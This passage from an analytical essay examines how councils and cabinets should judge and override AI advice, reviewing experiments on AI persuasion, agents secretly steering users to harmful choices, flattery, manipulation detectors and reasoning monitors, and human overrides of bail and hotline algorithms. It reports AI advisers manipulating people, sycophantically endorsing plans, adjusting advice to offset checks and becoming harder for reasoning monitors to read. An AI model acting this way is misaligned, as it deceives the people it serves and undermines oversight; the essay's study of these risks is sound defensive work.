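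An adviser may also adapt to being checked. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models this mathematically: an adviser that expects its client to consult a personal AI shifts its recommendation to offset the second opinion. If it wanted the council to spend £10 million and expected the other source to pull the figure down, it would recommend more than £10 million. A checker should therefore examine the evidence behind the figure instead of averaging the two recommendations, because the adviser would already have allowed for averaging.

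### From "manipulative" to "reject it"

Suppose the council now knows from the check that the advice was manipulative. The argument for rejecting it has two premises that need careful examination.

1. This advice is manipulative.
2. Manipulative advice gives the council no reason to do what it recommends.
3. If the advice gives the council no reason to do something, the council should not do it.
4. Therefore the council should not do what the advice recommends.

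The second premise is too strong, because manipulative advice can be true. The adviser may have used a frightening story about a school bus to sell a contract that is the best option. Philosophers distinguish evidence that a belief is false from evidence that only removes the support for it. Evidence of manipulation is usually the second kind. It shows that the council can't rely on the adviser's word, but not that the bridge is safe or that the contract is bad.

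The council can still use any part of the advice that it can check for itself, but not anything it took on trust, such as the ranking of the options or the assumption that the list was complete. Checking individual facts won't reveal what the adviser left out. If engineers have measured the corrosion and agree with the adviser's figure, it no longer matters where the figure came from. The Council of the European Union did something similar with virginiamycin when it rejected its scientific committee's conclusion but relied mainly on matters that the committee had analysed.

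The third premise fails because the council may have other reasons for the same decision. If its own engineers recommended replacing the bridge last year, their report is still as good as it was. The fallback may also be worse than the manipulative advice. The threshold formula assumes that *b* is above *m*, but if the only alternative were to close the bridge and cut off a hospital, the council might do best to follow advice it knew to be manipulative.

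It follows only that the council should give no weight to the parts of the advice it can't verify, and should decide based on what remains. Doing so discards the advice, but the council may still choose to build a new bridge.

### Discarding and reversing

Reversing the advice goes further than rejecting it, because it treats the advice as a reliable guide to what the council should avoid. That could work if there were only two options, if the adviser recommended the worse one more often than not, and if the adviser didn't expect the council to do the opposite. A council will rarely know that all three conditions hold. Advice often has no clear opposite either, since the opposite of a toll contract could be a lorry ban, a publicly funded bridge or no bridge at all.

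A policy of reversing suspicious advice also gives the adviser a way to control the council. Suppose it has learned that councillors do the opposite of any advice that looks manipulative. It can then get them to sign the toll contract by arguing against it with crude flattery and an invented deadline.

Discarding the advice mostly removes this power. The adviser can still make good advice look manipulative so that the council throws it out, but the council then uses a fallback it prepared itself, losing 20 points in the toll example. Reversing the advice could lose far more, most often when the suspicion was false. With a single warning sign, about nine in ten flagged recommendations are honest, so a council that reversed them all would usually be acting against good advice.

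The council may still do the opposite of what the adviser recommended, as long as it has reasons that would stand if the adviser had said nothing.

### Why value conflict needs a different standard

Suppose a hospital board rejects its adviser's choice of site because the adviser gave too little weight to remote villages. The board can do this without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. A probability threshold would be the wrong test, because there is no hidden fact to estimate and no base rate to consider. The board needs to state its own weight, show that the weight comes from its mandate or from a choice it was entitled to make, and show that ranking the sites again with that weight changes the order.

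The European judges drew a similar distinction. On scientific questions, they required institutions that rejected expert advice to give reasons of equal quality. On the level of risk that society should accept, they left the institutions broad discretion and would intervene only if an institution had made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. The scientific committee had no say in that choice, because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", as the court put it in the Pfizer case.

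The body's values also matter when it suspects manipulation, because *h*, *b* and *m* measure how good each outcome would be for it. A council that cares more about keeping future budgets free will give a lower value to being trapped in a bad contract, and will reject the advice on weaker suspicion. In *Alpharma* the judges held that the public authority should set this kind of threshold, and that it could consider how severe and how reversible the harm would be. An adviser that set the threshold for rejecting its own advice would be making a political choice on the council's behalf.

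A value conflict is easier to establish than manipulation, so members who suspect manipulation but can't support the charge may be tempted to claim a value conflict instead. The body can discourage this by asking them to rank the options using the adviser's own forecasts. A member who objects only to how the adviser weighs the outcomes has no reason to refuse.

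## Whether people notice manipulation and resist it

A threshold for rejecting advice is useful only if someone notices a warning sign and acts on it. Researchers have recently tested both steps, mostly with paid participants who chatted with an AI system online. Few participants noticed that a system was steering them, though well-timed warnings made some of them less likely to comply.

### Persuasion by AI and by human experts

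An adviser can be hard to resist without manipulating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by providing information.

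The human persuaders had several advantages. They were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and they chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
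| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed AI | The same | 0.0 |

The last two rows come from the second experiment, which 43 of the debaters returned for. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. On a like-for-like estimate, coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

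The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed its replies to about 92 seconds and cut its messages to about 55 words. Normally, the AI answered within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

The amount of information seems to explain much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. These are only correlations, and the restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiments don't show exactly which feature matters.

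Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is more worrying for a deciding body than the debaters' defeat, because a member who senses nothing wrong has no reason to ask for the claims to be checked.

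The fourth experiment used real money. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that had chatted about something else.

### Agents with a hidden objective

Those AI systems argued openly for a position, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with hidden goals. The study gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help them, a manipulative agent secretly promoted a harmful option, and an enhanced manipulative agent did the same but could draw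 on a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchasing scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6 per cent with the enhanced version and 28.3 per cent with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent.) In the personal scenarios the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent. The enhanced version's list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so a supplier would need only a hidden objective, and no expertise in psychology, to build a manipulative adviser.

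At least three-quarters of participants in every manipulated group called the agent helpful. In the purchasing scenarios, 13.2 per cent of participants who used the manipulative agent and 28.9 per cent of those who used the enhanced version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Fewer than 10 per cent did so in the personal scenarios. More participants may have had suspicions, since nobody asked them directly about the agent's motives.

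The experiment had only about 40 people in each group, and they lost nothing by choosing a useless product. People spending their own money, or the public's, might be more careful.

### Warnings during the conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning system could help. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, they instructed the chatbot to use one of five manipulative patterns: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful. The user then made a related choice. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, and participants could check both on Google.

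AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat. A separate AI model checks each exchange, and if it detects one of the five patterns, the dog barks and a message appears with the name of the suspected pattern and a prompt to reconsider. The warning doesn't change the chatbot's answer or recommend a decision. The researchers compared five groups of 30 people. Two groups got different versions of this warning, two got different kinds of briefing before the conversation, and one got no help.

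| Help given | Steered suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissible warning, the only kind of help that produced a statistically significant reduction. However, the differences between the four kinds of help were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that timely warnings work than that written replies don't.

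Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the ten scripted messages, and no kind of help reliably increased flagging. Some may have noticed a problem without clicking, and participants had little reason to flag a message the dog had just warned them about.

Following the chatbot was not always a mistake. When it flattered users, it complimented them and then made one suggestion, which may have been sensible. The hotel choice is the better test because participants had an independent way to see that the chatbot was favouring the worse option.

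### Disclosing tactics and motives

Smith and colleagues built a more detailed system called DISARM and tested it with 488 people in the United States. Participants picked a topic they were unsure about, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, and exchanged at least seven messages with an AI agent. The agent secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as taking large risks with their money. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

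After the agent's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the agent could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden motive it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

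These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the agent's objective than those of the 250 who chatted without disclosures. They also rated the advice as more biased, and the agent as less ethical and less reliable.

DISARM could make accurate disclosures because it could read the agent's plans. Before each reply, the agent wrote down which tactic and motive it would use, if any, and DISARM passed this on to the user. Smith and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. The 78 per cent is therefore an estimate of what disclosure could achieve with a nearly perfect detector. A council would not normally have a written plan from its adviser, so it would have to infer any hidden objective from the advice.

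The experiment also had no honest agent for comparison. If the notice simply made people distrust whatever the chatbot said, it would have worked equally well here but caused false overrides with a sound adviser. The researchers measured beliefs right after the conversation, so the result doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. One felt the agent pushing but couldn't tell which tactic it was using until they saw it tagged. Most ignored a permanent side panel that listed every tactic in detail, and had little interest in disclosures when the manipulation was already obvious. A deciding body might also ignore a long technical appendix about its adviser's possible biases.

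### Noticing and resisting are separate outcomes

The results of AI Watchdog suggest that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. Participants who received the dismissible warning followed the chatbot much less often, but they flagged only 4.3 per cent of its manipulative messages, about the same as those without help (3.7 per cent). Afterwards, they didn't report having seen more manipulation either. A council that judged its warning system by the number of reports from members would have abandoned the only version with a significant effect on decisions.

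People can also notice manipulation and still go along with it. Participants in the same experiment were most likely to flag the chatbot's claims to human memories, at 14 per cent, but followed 73.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. Those who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but didn't follow noticeably fewer suggestions. Similarly, in Sabour and colleagues' purchasing scenarios, participants mentioned an ulterior motive about twice as often when the agent had a list of tactics, but they switched to harmful options at almost the same rate.

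Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two shopping experiments. In one, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and labelling the products "Sponsored" made no significant difference. In the other, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

The gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it has several plausible explanations. Someone may recognise a sales tactic and still like the product, or may have no alternative ready. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing an AI is manipulating you doesn't tell you what to do about it. A warning may also prompt someone to check a hotel's price again without convincing her that the chatbot was manipulative. None of the experiments tested these explanations directly.

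Training is therefore a doubtful remedy on its own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 7,286 participants in total, that tested training against emotional manipulation. The training helped people identify the technique, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. Teaching councillors to recognise flattery might lead to more complaints about flattery without changing how they vote.

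People can also recognize manipulation too late. Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users sent personal messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". If members of a body have similar regrets after a vote, they need a way to reopen the decision.

### Ordinary advice

Most advice has no hidden objective, and people follow much of it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of these participants said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of a control group that had talked to the chatbot about hobbies. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues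 cite up to 79 per cent from a trial with 6,474 people, apparently a later version of the same research.

These percentages measure willingness to follow advice, not vulnerability to manipulation. Participants reported their own behaviour, and the researchers judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. A filter replaced those messages before anyone saw them. The trial does suggest that people often treat an AI's advice as more than a suggestion, even when researchers have told them to be cautious about it.

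*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. This tendency gives people some protection against bad advice that is poorly argued, but much less when it is argued well.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI advice can leave decisions unchanged. Some of the experiment's 572 participants acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average pledge was £25.80 among those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who had no advice. The differences were not statistically significant,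 but an experiment of this size could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. People can evidently admire an adviser without being swayed by it, so a body shouldn't treat its members' high opinion of a system as proof that they have lost their independence.

This result seems to conflict with the experiment in which Claude tripled the canvassers' effect on donations, probably because Claude was told to raise money, whereas Maier and colleagues didn't tell their advisers to persuade anyone. When they asked ChatGPT directly how it would split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising. It endorsed what the person planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.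 When it suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The stakes also differed, with a £1 bonus in the Claude experiment and a small chance of winning £97 in the other.

If that explanation is right, a deciding body should worry more about what its adviser was instructed and trained to do than about the adviser being an AI. A system whose supplier profits when councils adopt its recommendations is more like the fundraising Claude than the accommodating ChatGPT.

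Accommodation is also risky, because members are likely to be least suspicious of an adviser that tells them what they want to hear. The more participants felt that an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was, whether it was human or AI. In AI Watchdog, participants followed 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery, the highest rate for any pattern, and flagged only 4 per cent of the flattering messages.

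### Automated detectors

If people rarely notice manipulation, software might detect it for them. AI Watchdog's detector was an openly available model, Llama 3.3, given a written definition of each manipulative pattern. In the experiment it caught about seven-eighths of the scripted manipulative messages but also flagged about a quarter of the ordinary ones. A few of those flags may have been correct, since the chatbot sometimes used a pattern without being told to, but human coders found one in only 2 per cent of a sample of ordinary messages. More than a third of the chatbot's messages in the experiment were manipulative by design. If 2 per cent were, only about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

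Smith and colleagues had much worse results when they tried to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 of the agent's replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so the team abandoned it.

The difference probably comes from the kind of manipulation each team was looking for. Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for five patterns, which they had told the chatbot to make fairly obvious, and the agreement between their two human coders on whether a message was manipulative was 0.78. Smith and colleagues looked for 17 tactics and had deliberately made their agent subtle. A real adviser's manipulation is more likely to be subtle, and if two researchers can't agree on what counts as manipulation, it is unclear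 what a detector should learn to find.

Harmful advice is easier to detect than manipulation. Luettgau and colleagues trained a small model on examples graded by doctors, career coaches and other professionals, and it separated safe from clearly harmful advice with 96 per cent accuracy. A doctor can often tell from the words alone that a recommendation is dangerous, but whether a reply is manipulative can depend on the system's goal and what it has left out.

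Another approach is to read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. This can reveal a plan that the answer conceals, much as the agent's written plan did for DISARM. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5 worked this way, but OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what shaped its answer. A council should treat an alarm from such a monitor as a reason to investigate, but should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the advice is honest.

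### From individuals to committees

In all these experiments, people decided alone, usually within an hour and with little at stake. A cabinet or council has staff, colleagues and often several weeks to decide. None of the experiments measured how much difference that makes, but some of the results give an indication.

A committee should be better than one person at noticing manipulation, because only one member has to notice. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 20 per cent of participants flagged at least one manipulative message. If five councillors each had that chance, independently of one another, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them flagged a message.

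A committee usually needs a majority to resist manipulation, and it may do no better than an individual. Suppose a manipulative adviser has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each of five members independently, roughly the rate in Sabour and colleagues' purchasing scenarios. Its chance of persuading a majority is then 68 per cent. If the chance for each member is 42 per cent, the rate in the personal scenarios, the chance of persuading a majority falls to 35 per cent. Voting reduces the danger only if each member is more likely than not to resist.

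Real members aren't independent, since they read the same document and listen to each other. If the adviser's report misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others in the same way. Discussion could help if a member who notices a problem persuades the rest, but it could make things worse if a respected chair has already accepted the recommendation.

Knowing about an issue gives people a little protection against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. A committee's specialists may therefore be harder to persuade than its other members, but there is no reason to think they are immune.

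Staff can check claims, which participants in a short online chat had little chance to do. But if each check took ten minutes, the 37 claims from one conversation would take an official about six hours, which is one reason to consider limiting the length of advice. Staff may also pass on an AI's leanings without realising it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Doctors then prescribed those patients fewer of the medicines that doctors tend to overuse and ordered more tests for them. The paper attributes the direction of the change to cautious rules built into the AI's training. The change may well have been an improvement, but it shows that the chatbot influenced professional decisions through the patients. A minister who never opens the AI's report could similarly absorb its priorities from the officials who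 brief her.

An AI adviser's influence wears off with time if people stop consulting it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few bodies can wait that long, and one that consults its adviser at every meeting may renew the effect before it fades. The experiments don't show whether the effect of repeated advice accumulates or whether people learn to discount it. For a cabinet with a permanent AI adviser, that may matter more than the effect of any single conversation.

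## Whether people override advice at the right times

A body that resists its adviser's influence can still make worse decisions if it rejects the wrong recommendations. Researchers have used courts, a child-abuse hotline and laboratory experiments to test how well people choose which recommendations to reject. Most of the people they studied chose poorly, though some groups chose well.

### The break-even point

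Suppose each decision has one right option and one wrong one, and every mistake does the same harm. Overriding a recommendation then means choosing the other option, which prevents a mistake if the recommendation was wrong and causes one if it was right. Overrides therefore reduce total harm only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

If an adviser is right 90 times in 100 and a board overrides 20 recommendations at random, about 18 of those will have been sound and 2 wrong. The board loses 18 right decisions and gains 2, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 74 per cent. In general, if the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases and the board overrides a share *r*, of which a share *q* was wrong, the board's accuracy is

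*a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

This adviser makes 10 errors in every 100 recommendations, so to break even with it, the board must be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a sound one. To improve on the adviser, the board must also override fewer than 20 of the 100. If it overrode 20, then even if it caught all 10 errors, it would also discard 10 sound recommendations.

With more than two options, the board may replace one bad choice with another. If it finds the right option only half the time after rejecting a wrong recommendation, two-thirds of the advice it overrides must be wrong for it to break even. That share can be lower when accepting bad advice would do more harm than rejecting good advice. For example, a council that suspects manipulation behind a thirty-year toll contract can gain from overriding even if most of its suspicions are false.

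### Judges and a bail algorithm

The most detailed field evidence comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool estimated whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

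It is hard to tell which overrides were mistakes because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could use those judges' cases as an indication of how such defendants behave when free. They could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants but let the tool choose which ones.

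Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. A judge might accept the tool's ranking of defendants but think the court should tolerate more risk. She would override many recommendations to detain, yet her results would match the tool's at her release rate. A judge can do better or worse than the tool on this measure only if she ranks defendants differently.

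On average, overriding the tool raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Ninety per cent did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version of the paper.

A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges to trust, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Examining their overrides wouldn't help either, because the better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Both groups also had similar politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

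These judges had a fairly good tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk tools in criminal courts, including the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw that tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them. One analysis of the trial found that the tool misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and recommended cash bail too often, so judges who often overrode it may have been right to.

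The review concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It finds no sign that judges rely on them too much, and in Virginia their influence on sentencing declined over time. But the review finds little evidence about when overrides improve decisions, so judges' low rate of agreement with the tools isn't reassuring by itself.

### Hotline workers and a faulty score

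A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how people respond to wrong advice. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the tool estimated a high risk that the county would later remove a child from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some inputs and showing wrong scores.

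In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases with a mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those whose label the corrected score did not support. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others.

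Those extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases in the same range. This matters because the corrected score is only another estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right.

The workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, and below the highest scores they were not clearly better at spotting overestimates. Many of the errors were also small. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply follow the score, especially since closing a labelled case took extra effort.

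### Doctors, recruiters and volunteers

The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite give mixed results. In one, doctors who departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, mostly had no measurable reason to, and many did no better than chance. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. Both studies concern written guidelines, not AI. In a third, AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

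In one hiring study, managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Too little scrutiny can also do harm. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Recruiters with a more accurate AI did worse than those with a less accurate one, because they spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI blindly. If boards behave the same way, they could be less likely to catch the rare errors of a very reliable adviser.

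Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people correct the least accurate advice in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people, over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each prediction started from a recommendation by a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and the other 108 had to submit it unchanged.

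The people who could adjust the recommendations made slightly worse predictions, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4. They changed 60 per cent of the recommendations with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and made smaller changes to the worst ones than to the others. They were still more confident in their predictions than participants who could not adjust the recommendations.

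The task gave participants little chance to succeed. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used, and nobody told them how accurate their predictions were. If a pupil with an excellent profile did badly in the test, participants could not have known it from the profile. The experiment is good evidence that being free to adjust advice doesn't help without extra information, but it doesn't show that an official with her own files would do as badly.

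Incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected how participants judged defendants in two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The support came either before or after participants gave their own view.

### Admissions officers shown different scores

Experts may take less notice of a score than its designers expect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of applicants. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

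When the models disagreed, applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often if the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger disagreements had no consistent effect. The result doesn't completely rule out an influence, though. The margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of these applicants' admission rate of about 4 per cent.

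Lee and colleagues suggest that officers treated the score as one input among many, but officers may have mostly ignored it. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but the models learned from the university's past decisions, so that would happen even if no officer looked at the scores. The experiment does show that a score can have little influence on the people who receive it. It can't show whether officers decided well, since admissions have no agreed right answer.

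Recommendations may have more influence when they protect people from blame. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer because the recommendation reduced the blame they would face if a decision turned out badly. The university's scores came with no recommendation, so they may have given officers less protection from blame.

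### Overrides and race

An overall accuracy figure may not show who is harmed by the errors. According to Lee and colleagues' account of Albright's research, Kentucky judges replaced the recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, and their discretion widened the racial gap in detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar pattern in Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, where departures from the algorithm's advice meant longer sentences for Black people.

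Lee and colleagues cite a study of the same Allegheny County hotline, in which workers' overall judgement reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9 per cent, from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone. The best bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were also fairer than the tool. Neither removing nor protecting discretion guarantees equal treatment, so an organisation has to check whose cases its staff override and in which direction.

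### Information, feedback and time

People who override well seem to use relevant information that the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling judges' release decisions from the information the bail tool had. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their models and would have decided better by applying their usual habits consistently, without reacting to the other details of each case.

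The weaker and better judges relied on different details. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, such as one about a threat to a witness. When the researchers asked judges what mattered in setting cash bail, the weaker judges gave far more importance to race than the better ones did, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

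It also helped that hotline workers could look up the family's records themselves. The software fault affected the score but not the records. Most workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. A ministry that got all its figures from its AI adviser would have no separate records to check those figures against.

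Feedback helps people learn which of their hunches to trust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare experiments in which members of the public predicted reoffending. Participants performed relatively well when they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies without feedback.

Real decisions rarely give such complete feedback. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but she can't find out that someone she detained would have behaved. This could make her too cautious. In the bail study, weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who was arrested for serious violence while on release, but their results did not detectably improve.

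Feedback about the adviser can be just as one-sided. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. If a board reviews only the advice that failed, it will probably learn to override too often. It also needs to review sound advice, including sound advice it rejected, to the extent that anyone can tell what would have happened if the board had followed it.

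The evidence that time matters is weaker. Bail judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes, while hotline workers had time to inspect the records. Earlier research also links time pressure to relying too much on automated advice. But the courts and the hotline differed in many other ways, and none of these field studies varied the time available. De-Arteaga and colleagues based their explanation partly on conversations with county staff.

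### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

If most people override badly, a rule that guarantees human oversight could do more harm than good. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this argument after examining 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies then make flawed or controversial tools seem acceptable because a human has the final say, without fixing anything about the tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the junior official who failed to step in. (California's vetoed AB 2575 tried to stop defendants from using a similar argument in court.)

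Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than leaving decisions to the algorithm. This oversight begins before an agency adopts a tool. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, with or without a human in charge. The agency must then publish its justification for public review and win democratic approval for the proposal before using the tool.

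Several cases, including that of the hotline workers, suggest that Green is too pessimistic about people. Another comes from a trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used algorithmic alerts to support students. The advisers learned about money troubles, career plans and family circumstances that the algorithm had no data on. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial's records and estimated that two in three interventions plausibly used such knowledge to choose the right help for the right student. After six years, the programme had increased the graduation rate by 7 per cent.

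The word "plausibly" matters because the statistical test checks for a pattern that expert choices must produce but that other things can produce too. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so the higher graduation rate could have come from the alerts or simply from more attention. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State saw significant benefits.

These cases weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not his proposal. An agency like Allegheny County's could cite its own results as evidence that its staff catch errors, which is what he asks for. The bail court would have struggled to do so. His proposal is harder to apply to a cabinet. A court handles thousands of similar cases in a few years, whereas a cabinet may decide only once whether to build a nuclear power station. A cabinet could test its ministers on old decisions with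 known outcomes, though they might remember what happened.

A body that approves an adviser in advance still needs to be able to override it, since a good system can sometimes give bad advice. Green's argument is strongest against a body that treats its right to override as a reason not to examine the adviser first.

### Honest tools and manipulative advisers

The tools in these studies made mistakes, but none was trying to win anyone's agreement. The studies therefore measure the harm from false overrides much better than the benefit of catching manipulation.

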